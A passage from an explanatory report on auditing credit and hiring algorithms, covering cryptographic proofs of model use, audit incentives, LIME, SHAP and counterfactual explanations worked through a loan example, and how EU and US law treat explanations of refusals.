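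The lender first gives the auditor a commitment, a digital fingerprint of the model that no longer matches if anyone changes a parameter. A second fingerprint covers a set of test inputs that the regulator has approved. For each test, the lender supplies a proof that the committed model produced the reported output from an input in the approved set. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters.

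For a small neural network with about 7,800 parameters, trained on German credit records, a workstation took 0.74 seconds to produce each proof and 0.15 seconds to check it. At that speed, an audit of 2,000 applications would need about 25 minutes of proving and five minutes of checking. The process is several orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but the delay hardly matters for an occasional audit.

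It matters a great deal for a hiring tool that reads CVs with a large language model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026) says the technique still needs research and development, and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered the technique as a product.

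Even a valid proof leaves several questions open:

- **Is this the model applicants face?** The lender could commit to one model and use another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap.
- **Were the inputs real?** The proof shows that an input was on the approved list, but not that the list resembles real applicants or that the facts are correct. The woman whom SmartLoan refused because of an outdated income figure could have received a flawless proof that the model calculated her score correctly.
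- **Is it exactly the same calculation?** Current tools round the model's numbers, with relative errors of up to about 0.1%, which could change a decision very close to the threshold.
- **Is the result lawful?** A discriminatory model can produce valid proofs all day.

Secure hardware can help with the first question. The model runs in a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement of what program it ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* proposes this for grant applications, so that a rejected applicant or an appeals board could check which model assessed a proposal. The method is practical for larger models, but everyone has to trust the hardware manufacturer. Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe an option that needs less computation, which is to seal every decision into a chain of records and prove only a random sample. This gives the auditor a statistical guarantee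 rather than certainty.

Other researchers try to prove facts about fairness directly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to its training data and model parameters and proves that training on the data produced the parameters. An auditor can later request any calculation on them and receive a proof of the result. FairProof certifies that a model treats similar individuals alike, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Certified but Private* (2026).

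OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), comes closest to closing the deployment gap because it also checks the answers that real clients receive. It guarantees that the provider uses the committed model for the "vast majority" of client queries. This is strong for the field, but an auditor would want to know how large the remaining minority could be, because 2.5% was enough to change the lender's verdict.

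### When audits discourage explainability

Better detection changes how companies behave before an audit as well as during it. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, use an economic model to ask whether the threat of an audit makes a firm more or less willing to build an algorithm that people can understand. The firm chooses a level of explainability *x* and a probability *p* of complying with the law, so as to minimise

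*C*(*x*) + *Ψ*(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *η*(*x*) × *F*

The first term is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would otherwise be, including any loss of performance. The second is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm can find its own faults more easily. The rest is the expected fine, which is the product of the probability of misconduct, the probability *m* of an audit, the probability *η*(*x*) that the audit finds the misconduct, and the fine *F*.

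Explainability helps a firm police itself, but it may also help an auditor find the firm's misconduct. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of misconduct, a 50% chance of being audited and a possible fine of €1 million. If a more explainable model raises the auditor's chance of finding misconduct from 30% to 60%, the expected fine rises from €30,000 to €60,000. Unless the more explainable model saves the firm over €30,000 on compliance, the firm is better off with the opaque one. The firm may even profit from making its model harder to understand than it would have been without audits.

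If explainability does not affect the auditor's success, the conflict disappears and audits always encourage explainability. But the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance if the auditor has no chance of detecting misconduct in its existing technology.

Forcing firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can either increase or reduce their investment in explainability. A regulator may take high explainability as a sign of compliance and audit the firm less, which rewards the investment. Or she may audit the firm more, because she is more likely to find a violation. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". They find that disclosure reduces explainability when fines are small and explainability makes audits much more effective but does little to lower the cost of compliance. Under those conditions, they suggest that the regulator commit to not targeting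 explainable firms, or that the law set a minimum standard of explainability.

The argument is purely theoretical and assumes that audits never find an innocent firm guilty. It gives regulators a reason to rely on outcome tests where they can, though not to abandon audits. Selection rates and pairs of CVs reveal as much about an opaque model as about a points table, so a firm gains nothing by hiding its reasoning from these tests. In the theoretical model, the regulator has to prove misconduct, but Lambin and Raizonville note that making firms demonstrate their innocence would greatly strengthen the incentive to invest in explainability.

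## How a single decision is explained

Outcome tests work even on an opaque model, but they don't give a refused applicant the reasons she can demand under the GDPR or Regulation B. If nobody can read those reasons directly from the model, the lender usually turns to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision without changing the model. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are three of the best-known methods. They measure different things, so a lender can apply all three correctly and get three different accounts of the same refusal.

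### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 1 and approves everyone who scores at least 0.50. Its model uses only monthly income and arrears, the amount by which a person is behind on existing debts. The bank has four kinds of applicant, all equally common, with these scores:

| | No arrears | €500 in arrears |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 a month | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| €2,000 a month | 0.55 | 0.25 |

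Marta earns €3,000 a month and is €500 in arrears, so she scores 0.35 and the bank refuses her. The model can also score people whose figures are not in the table. If *i* is income in thousands of euros and *a* is arrears in hundreds, the rule is

*f* = 0.3*i* − 0.05 − *a*(0.04*i* − 0.02)

A bank with a model this simple could just tell Marta the rule, but an analyst explaining a real credit model may only be able to send it applications and look at the scores.

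### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method finds a simple formula that approximates the model for applications similar to Marta's. It has four steps:

1. The analyst makes many altered copies of Marta's application, such as one with an income of €2,900 and arrears of €450.
2. She runs each copy through the model and records the score.
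3. She gives each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the real application, so that the closest copies count most.
4. She fits a linear formula to the weighted scores, using only a few features, and reads its coefficients.

If only very close copies count, the formula for Marta is approximately

score = 0.35 + 0.10 × (extra income in thousands) + 0.10 × (arrears paid off in hundreds)

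Paying off €100 of arrears would therefore raise her score about as much as earning another €1,000 a month.

The analyst chooses *σ*, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. If she makes it so large that all four kinds of applicant count equally, the fitted coefficient for income doubles to 0.20 and the one for arrears falls to 0.08. This is because extra income helps people without arrears three times as much as it helps Marta, and the formula now averages the two effects. A smaller *σ* seems better for a letter to Marta, but the method doesn't require it.

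The analyst also chooses how to measure distance, how many features the formula may contain, how many copies to make and how to alter them. The last choice was easier in the original paper, which dealt with text and images, because the researchers could delete a word or grey out part of a picture. There is no obvious way to delete an income, so she has to decide how far to vary it and whether to vary arrears at the same time. Computing time is rarely an obstacle for this kind of model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain one prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

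A straight-line formula may fit badly if the model's scores vary erratically even among similar applications. The analyst can measure how closely the formula matches the model's scores for the copies, and should report that figure with the coefficients.

### SHAP

The LIME coefficients describe what would happen if Marta's circumstances changed. SHAP instead compares her with other applicants. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed taking the difference between a person's score and the average score and dividing it among that person's features. The rule for doing this comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint gain among the players who produced it.

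The average score at Marta's bank is 0.50. Among people with her income, it is 0.60, and among people with her arrears, it is 0.30. With both facts known, it is her own score of 0.35. The effect of adding each fact depends on which one the analyst adds first:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25 |
| Arrears first | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
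| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+0.075** | **−0.225** |

The two values add up to −0.15, the difference between Marta's score and the average. Her arrears account for the low score, while her income raised it slightly.

For any number of features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the average score when only the features in *S* are known. The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always one half. With 20 features, the sum for each feature covers more than 500,000 sets, so software normally estimates the values from a sample.

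Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference in scores, a feature missing from the case must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They also show that LIME's formula gives SHAP values if the analyst uses one particular set of weights. With LIME's usual weights, it can break the first or third condition.

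SHAP still depends on the analyst's judgement, because the proof applies only once she has decided how to calculate the averages *v*(*S*). The analyst first has to choose whom to compare Marta with. If she uses only the two kinds of applicant whom the bank approves, the average score is 0.70, and the shares become +0.10 for income and −0.45 for arrears. This comparison may be more relevant if Marta wants to know why the bank refused her but approved others.

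The analyst also has to choose between conditional and marginal averages. A conditional average covers only people who share the features of Marta's that are known so far. For a marginal average, the analyst keeps those features and fills in the rest from applicants in general, whether or not the features normally go together. Both methods give the same answer at Marta's bank because income and arrears are unrelated there, but they differ when features are correlated.

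Suppose another bank's model uses only arrears, and scores people 0.30 if they have any and 0.70 if they don't. Half of all applicants have arrears, so the average score is 0.50. The bank also records postcodes, which the model ignores. Half the applicants live in the north of the city, where 80% have arrears, and half in the south, where 20% do. The bank refuses a northerner with arrears:

| | Average with only postcode known | SHAP value of postcode | SHAP value of arrears |
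|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |

Conditional averages assign postcode almost a third of the responsibility for a score it did not affect, because where someone lives helps to predict whether they have arrears. If the bank named postcode in a refusal letter, it would give a reason the model never used, so marginal averages seem safer for such letters.

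Marginal averages have a different fault. They may require the analyst to score unrealistic combinations of traits, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years' work experience. The training data probably included no one like that, so the score may be meaningless. Conditional averages avoid this problem, and an auditor might prefer them for finding which groups tend to get low scores.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages, but several of their methods for computing these values treat the features as independent, which gives marginal averages. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions as natural and common. A bank that reports a SHAP value should therefore state which version it used and whom it included in the average.

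### Counterfactual explanations

A bank could also leave out the arithmetic and tell Marta what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received a loan if she had earned £45,000. They doubted that laypeople could use the kind of formula LIME produces. Simplifying such a formula, or applying it to more cases, tends to make it less accurate, and researchers had not yet found a way to explain these limits to the public.

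To find a counterfactual, the analyst searches for an application *x*′ that reaches a target score *y*′ but stays as close as possible to the real application *x*. She minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from *x*. She repeats the search with larger values of *λ* until the score is close enough to the target, which for Marta is 0.50. Any of these changes would have been enough:

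- arrears of €350 instead of €500;
- an income of €4,500 instead of €3,000;
- an income of €3,500 and arrears of €400.

The second is consistent with the SHAP result, in which income counted in Marta's favour, because her income can be above average and still too low to make up for her arrears.

Which change counts as the smallest depends on the distance *d*. Suppose the analyst records income in thousands of euros and arrears in single euros, and simply adds up the differences. The income change then has a size of 1.5 and the arrears change a size of 150, so the search will recommend earning €1,500 more a month over paying off €150. To prevent this, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance between an applicant and the median:

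*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

At Marta's bank, this deviation is €500 for income and €250 for arrears. Dividing by it gives the income change a size of 3 and the arrears change a size of 0.6, so the search selects the smaller change, paying off the €150 in arrears. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Their own experiment shows how much the choice of formula matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, using squared differences without adjusting for scale produced an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Using the formula above left the grade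 average unchanged and produced an exam score of 34.9.

Even with a better distance measure, the search may suggest changes that a person can't make. An applicant can't become younger or undo a payment she missed last year. The analyst can exclude such features from the search, but then the applicant may never learn that her age affected the decision, which she would want to know if she thought the refusal was unlawful. Changing one feature can also change another. If Marta moved to a job that paid €4,500, she would have less time with her current employer, and a real model might lower her score for that.

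Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignore these side effects because they want people to use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, and a mistake in one figure usually leaves the others unchanged. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This seems important, because a bank that would rather not lend to Marta could truthfully tell her about the €4,500 income and never mention the €150.

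### What each method is good for in law

Computer scientists usually treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers treat it as a means to ends such as holding a company to account. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) draw this distinction in *Get Your Act Together*, which compares explainability research with EU law and was written while the AI Act was still a draft. An explanation can therefore describe the algorithm well and still be useless for its legal purpose.

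| Legal use | Most suitable output | Did its inventors design it for this? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a refusal | SHAP values from marginal averages, with the most negative first | Partly. Lundberg and Lee wanted to help people understand predictions, but did not write about refusal letters |
| Grounds for contesting it | Several counterfactuals and a list of the data used | Yes, for the counterfactuals |
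| Advice on what to change | Counterfactuals limited to things the applicant can alter | Yes |
| Evidence for a regulator | LIME or SHAP on many cases, to find features worth testing | Partly. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to expose untrustworthy models |

American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and SHAP comes closest to meeting this requirement because it ranks the features by their contribution to the score. Marta's letter would then mention only her arrears. A counterfactual is riskier because the bank could cite the €4,500 figure to justify giving "insufficient income" as a reason, even though her income had raised her score.

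To contest a decision, an applicant has to find something wrong with it. A counterfactual helps if the mistake is in the data, as it did for the woman who realised from SmartLoan's explanation that the company had her income wrong. It helps less if the data are right but the rule is unfair. Marta might argue that the bank should ignore arrears on a bill she is disputing, but a counterfactual about her income would give her no reason to raise the point.

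Regulators need evidence about the system more than about Marta. They can use LIME to find leads. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones. The model classified 94% of new posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheist group. An inspector who found something similar in a hiring tool would know which feature to vary in her paired tests.

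Counterfactuals can reveal discrimination but can't rule it out. In the law school experiment, the closest counterfactuals for both Black students in the published examples changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, even though the same network had scored them. An employer therefore can't show that its hiring tool is free of sex discrimination by producing a thousand counterfactuals that leave sex unchanged. Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

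### What courts and authorities required in 2025

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the EU treated contesting the decision as the main purpose of an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. It referred to earlier official guidelines that call for simple ways to communicate the reasons or criteria behind a decision. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result, which closely resembles a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues had recommended counterfactuals eight years earlier, although they argued then that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

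A counterfactual alone may not be enough, because the Court also said that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. If the bank tells Marta only that she needed €150 less in arrears, she does not learn that it also used her income. The bank would be safer listing the data it used and adding two or three counterfactuals. A short list of SHAP values in plain words might also be acceptable, but a chart of 200 coefficients would probably fail for the same reason as a complex formula. If Marta wants to check that her data are correct, she can request them under a separate part of Article 15.

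Data protection authorities have penalised companies that explained much less than this. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications and answered questions about them with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025) concludes that a generic description is not enough, and that people need enough detail to understand the reasoning and assess whether it was fair. That standard of detail is the law firm's reading and goes somewhat further than the Court's wording.

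The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892* reports that some of the rejected applicants had good credit scores. An explanation of the score alone would have been little use to them, just as CK's favourable score did not explain why she could not get a phone contract. The company would have had to explain the whole decision, including any rule it applied after calculating the score. An analyst can produce such an explanation with any of the three methods if she queries the complete system, not just the scoring model.

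In a decision on credit scoring, Austria's data protection authority also required explanations that an average person can understand, rather than technical documentation, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The authority let one company, Unsere Wasserkraft, continue making automated decisions because they were necessary for its contracts, but required it to explain their logic and give people a way to challenge them.

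American lenders now have less official guidance on how to explain a refusal of credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, withdrew two circulars about refusal notices on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. One covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and the other covered the proper use of sample forms. Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, even when they use a complex model.

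The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act could be harder to satisfy with these methods than the GDPR. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the methods, in their current form, would be appropriate under Article 86, because when a model is complex, their output may reveal no more about the model's decision rule than the decision itself does.

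## How to tell whether an explanation is true

An explanation can be true and still reveal nothing new about a model, and it can sound revealing and be false. Suppose Marta's bank writes that it refused her loan mainly because of her arrears. An auditor could ask four separate questions about the letter:

- Is it faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed?
- Is it stable, so that a slightly different applicant, or a second run of the same method, would get nearly the same explanation?
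- Would another accepted method name the same reason?
- Is it informative, meaning that it narrows down which rules the bank could be using, beyond what the score already shows?

An explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. If the bank wrote only that it refused Marta because she scored 0.35, the explanation would be faithful and stable, but she would learn nothing from it.

### Checking the explanation against the model

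A counterfactual is the easiest explanation to check. If the bank claims that Marta would have got the loan with arrears of €350, the auditor submits her application with that figure and sees whether the score reaches 0.50. This takes only one query, but it must go to the version of the model that refused Marta.

SHAP values are harder to check, because a false set can have the right total. Marta's true values are +0.075 for income and −0.225 for arrears. If the bank swapped them, it would wrongly blame her income, but the total would still be −0.15. The auditor therefore has to recompute the values, or change the features and see how the score responds. Clearing Marta's arrears raises her score from 0.35 to 0.85, while cutting her income to €2,000 lowers it to 0.25. This fits the true values, because her arrears lowered her score and her income raised it.

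For models with many features, researchers turn this kind of test into a single score. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how far the prediction moves. The paper's first measure of faithfulness also alters features, and checks whether the prediction moves as the explanation implies. Scores range from −1 to 1. Among fairly accurate models, on cases that every model got right, feature ablation averaged 0.82, SHAP 0.28 and LIME 0.13.

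Feature ablation's clear lead is weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful, because the method and the measure do almost the same thing, as Pereira and colleagues point out. Their second measure removes features in the order of importance that the explanation gives them. On the same group of cases, the three methods scored almost equally on this measure, between 0.53 and 0.57. If an auditor lets a company choose the measure of faithfulness, the company may therefore be able to determine the result. More accurate models did not consistently have better explanations, so a lender can't cite its model's accuracy as evidence that the explanations in its letters are true.

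### Explanations that change

LIME and SHAP software usually relies on random samples, so the same application can get a different explanation on each run. An auditor can measure this variation by repeating the run with a different random seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does this with census records to establish a baseline. Only changes larger than that baseline can be attributed to something else, such as recording age in bands instead of years.

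SHAP explanations also vary with the people an applicant is compared with. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) drew several comparison groups of 100 people and also examined how much explanations differed because of the trained model. The model generally caused more of the disagreement on small datasets, such as one with 988 German credit records, while the explanation method caused more of it on large ones, such as one with 45,000 borrowers. A bank can reduce the disagreement caused by the method by using a larger comparison group, but this would not reduce the disagreement caused by the model.

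To test how explanations respond to small changes in an applicant's data, Pereira and colleagues made 20 slightly altered copies of each case. In the group described above, the explanations changed by an average of 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for SHAP, where 0 means no change. LIME was therefore the most stable method, although it was the least faithful on their first measure. These results are compatible because a method that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable. The figure for SHAP may be partly noise, because the researchers used only 200 samples per explanation on datasets averaging 93 features.

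Averages can hide rare failures. In one group of models, the average change for feature ablation never exceeded 0.9, but the largest single change was 72.6.

A sudden change in an explanation can come from the model rather than the explanation method. If a model treats applicants aged 29 and 30 very differently, a faithful explanation has to change between them too. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability is a property of the model and method together. If so, a vendor can't show that its explanations are stable by citing tests of SHAP on a different model.

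### Methods that disagree

Explanation methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an earlier study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six methods to four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With four features, moving the third-ranked one to the top lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.4. Two lenders using the same model but different explanation methods could therefore easily give the same applicant different principal reasons in their letters.

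*XALIGN* (2026) reports a milder version of this on German credit records. Two forms of SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for the loan's length and amount and for the state of the applicant's checking account. For some other values, they disagreed about how much a feature mattered, or even whether it helped or hurt.

Sarpong and Commey argue that when explanation methods disagree, there is usually no answer to which one is right, because the methods are based on different assumptions about what it means for a feature to matter. LIME and SHAP gave different accounts of Marta's income for this reason, and both were correct. But if two programs are supposed to calculate the same quantity, such as SHAP values with the same comparison group, a large discrepancy means that at least one has a bug or too few samples.

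The first kind of disagreement is a legal problem because a bank that picks a method after seeing the results can pick the most convenient true reason. A regulator could prevent this by making the bank choose one method in advance and use it for everyone. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since LIME and the usual form of SHAP both query the model about unrealistic applicants, which could make both explanations wrong.

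According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models of different types can have different SHAP values even when they make the same predictions. Each set of values may be faithful to its own model. But a bank that replaces its model could start giving different reasons for the same refusals, and an auditor who looked only at the decisions would see no change.

### What an explanation rules out

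Even a faithful, stable explanation on which every method agrees may say very little about the bank's rule. Günther and colleagues give this complaint a mathematical form. They start with a set *F* of all the rules that the bank might be using, given what an outsider already knows. If *f* is the real rule and *x* is the applicant, they define two smaller sets:

- *F*ₚ contains every rule in *F* that gives *x* the same score as *f*.
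- *F*ₑ contains every rule in *F*ₚ that also has the same explanation at *x*.

An explanation is informative if *F*ₑ is less complex than *F*ₚ. Excluding a few rules isn't enough, because the remaining ones might still allow almost any behaviour.

They measure complexity by how well a set of rules can fit nonsense. Take *n* applicants at random and toss a coin for each, labelling heads +1 and tails −1. Then find the rule in the set whose scores, which here run from −1 to 1, match the labels best. The average match over many repetitions is the Rademacher complexity:

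*R*ₙ(*F*) = average of max [ (1/*n*) Σ *σᵢ* *g*(*xᵢ*) ]

Here *σᵢ* is the label of applicant *xᵢ*, and the maximum is over all rules *g* in the set. If the set contains a rule for every possible pattern, the complexity is 1. If it contains only one rule, the complexity is 0, because that rule's matches and mismatches cancel out on average.

Suppose Marta knows her score of 0.35, and the bank tells her truthfully that her score rises at a rate of 0.10 per extra €1,000 of income. With *i* for income in thousands of euros and her arrears unchanged, both of these rules fit:

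Rule A: 0.35 + 0.10(*i* − 3)

Rule B: 0.35 + 0.10(*i* − 3) − 0.10(*i* − 3)²

| Monthly income | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| €3,000 (Marta) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| €3,500 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| €4,500 | 0.50 | 0.275 |

Under rule A, Marta would get the loan if she earned €4,500, while under rule B no income would be enough. A bank probably wouldn't choose a rule that marks people down for earning more, but fitting a complicated model to past records might produce one, and Marta can't exclude that possibility based on what the bank told her.

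This example generalises to a proof for slopes, which LIME approximates if it counts only very close copies. Any smooth rule that fits the coin tosses well can be bent in a tiny area around Marta so that it has the right score and slope there. No other applicants fall in that area, so the rule fits their labels as well as before. Knowing the slope therefore does not reduce the complexity at all.

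Marta's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and on its scores for cases that share at least one feature value with her, so SHAP may be easier to defeat than its comparison with the whole population suggests. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the number of questions is unlimited, the tree can fit everyone else's labels without changing its scores for the cases that share a feature value with her.

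The results for each type of explanation are:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the rule could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Any differentiable function | Slopes are limited and can't change too quickly |
| One counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has limited depth, or slopes are limited and the bank also gives the new score |
| The closest possible counterfactual | (none of these) | Always, for the same kinds of rule |
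| SHAP values | A tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree has limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (none of these) | Always, for trees |

An anchor is a statement such as "we refuse people who earn under €3,200 and are over €400 in arrears", together with the share of such people for whom it is true. If it is true for 95%, a deep enough tree can put the exceptions wherever the coin tosses require. If it is true for everyone, it rules out every tree that approves a noticeable share of such people. The closest possible counterfactual similarly guarantees that every application closer to Marta's would fail. Ordinary software doesn't provide this guarantee, since it stops at the first nearby application that succeeds.

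These results assume that the bank is honest and calculates every explanation exactly, so better software won't avoid them. But they depend heavily on what the outsider already knows. Marta's bank has only four kinds of applicant, all equally common. If she knows that, her SHAP values imply that the other three scores add up to 1.65, and that people with her income and no arrears score 0.60 more than people with an income of €2,000 and her arrears, which narrows the possibilities a lot. The theorem about deep trees doesn't apply here because it assumes that features vary continuously, so that two applicants almost never have the same income. The proof also doesn't cover the yes-or-no answers and age bands in many real credit records.

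The positive results have limits too, because Günther and colleagues can prove whether an explanation is informative but not yet how informative it is. Credit models often add up hundreds of small trees, and 300 trees with four levels each are equivalent to one tree with up to 1,200 levels. Because that depth is still limited, SHAP values for such a model are formally informative, but perhaps only negligibly.

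### What a person needs to contest a decision

Günther and colleagues base their doubts about Article 86 of the AI Act on these theorems. They anticipate the objection that Marta wants to know why the bank refused her and has no interest in reconstructing its model. They answer that nobody can judge a method from isolated explanations. In practice, every method examines how the model treats other cases, so its output ought to reveal something about those cases. This is a good reason for researchers to use the paper's definition, but it doesn't show that the law requires an informative explanation.

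One of their own theorems supports the opposing view. Suppose the bank's model adds a separate amount for each feature. The SHAP value of arrears is then exactly the amount by which Marta's arrears moved her score from the average. If that amount could jump without limit as arrears change, the SHAP value is uninformative about what her score would be at €450. But the bank would still have given her a true and relevant reason, which seems to be one of the main elements of the decision that Article 86 requires it to explain.

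The reply is weaker when Marta tries to use what the bank told her. Suppose she owed €300, but the bank recorded €500 by mistake, and its letter says that €350 would have been low enough. She can't conclude from this that she should have got the loan, because a strange enough rule could approve her at €350 and refuse her at €300. The bank can settle the matter by rerunning her application with €300, so a right to a rerun would help her more than a better explanation.

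If the data were correct and she wants to pay off her debts and reapply, she has to rely on the explanation for longer. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) write that such an applicant is likely to assume that paying off more than the bank suggested would also work, and that being two years older by then won't matter. With a complex model, either assumption could be false.

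They propose that the provider state where the explanation holds. In their example, a refused applicant without savings learns that she should save 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). She also learns that this will work as long as she does not open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might alter the result. They prove that a counterfactual explanation is informative, even for a complex model, if it comes with a region in which it is guaranteed to hold. They also prove that SHAP values become informative if the bank guarantees that they vary little among similar people.

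Marta's bank could truthfully tell her that it approves anyone with an income of at least €2,800 and arrears of at most €300. This is much more useful to her than one example of a successful application. The region covered by such a guarantee could be too small to be useful, but the card would show that. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings. Under Article 86 the deployer must provide the explanation, so a bank that bought its model might need the vendor to work out the region.

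A counterfactual is a fact about the model that anyone with access can test, and SHAP values follow from the model's scores by a fixed formula. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that post-hoc explanations can't support a genuine challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. The paper also repeats a criticism from 2017 that data protection rights do not require explanations to be faithful. That criticism is much weaker in the EU since the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which entitles people to an explanation of the principles "actually applied".

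### How many cases an outsider would need

Companies can give misleading explanations, so an auditor may not want to trust them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how much she can verify if the company gives her only a random sample of applications with their decisions and explanations. A group of applicants who pooled their refusal letters would be in the same position.

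An explanation here is a simple rule that should hold within a region of similar applicants. This definition covers anchors and roughly describes LIME. To check Marta's explanation, the auditor has to find other applicants in Marta's region and see whether the rule predicts the decisions they received. If the smallest region covers a share *λ* of all applicants, the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/*λ*. Just to find ten people in a region that covers 1% of applicants, the auditor needs about 1,000 cases. For a region that covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about ten million.

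A precise estimate takes more. Suppose she wants to know how many explanations are wrong for more than a share *γ* of their region, and will accept a relative error of *ε* in that limit. The researchers prove that an auditor can do this with a number of cases on the order of

1 / (*λγ*²*ε*²)

For *λ* = 1%, *γ* = 10% and *ε* = 20%, this is 250,000, before constants and some smaller terms.

The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features *d* grows. In an artificial example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different answer from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any straight-line explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data. With 20 features, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

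Explanations may be easier to audit on real credit data than in this example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect anchors to be auditable on records with few features, and their framework leaves out SHAP because its values don't correspond to any region. The biggest restriction is that their auditor can't submit applications of her own. If she could, she would submit 300 realistic applications inside Marta's region. If the rule predicted every decision, she could be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than 1% of such applications. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, and that a group of users without that access can never guarantee that the explanations are trustworthy.

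A pool of letters may still expose a contradiction if the company has declared what type of model it uses. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a rule under which an income above 50,000 helps one gender and hurts the other. No linear model can do this, so letters showing the pattern would disprove a bank's claim that its model is linear.

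### A procedure for auditors

The AI Act does not specify a technique for auditing explanations, as Verma and colleagues note. An auditor with query access and a reliable log could proceed as follows:

1. Before she selects any cases, the bank declares its type of model, its explanation method, the comparison group, the number of samples and how the method fills in missing features. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of such choices for researchers, which could be adapted for banks.
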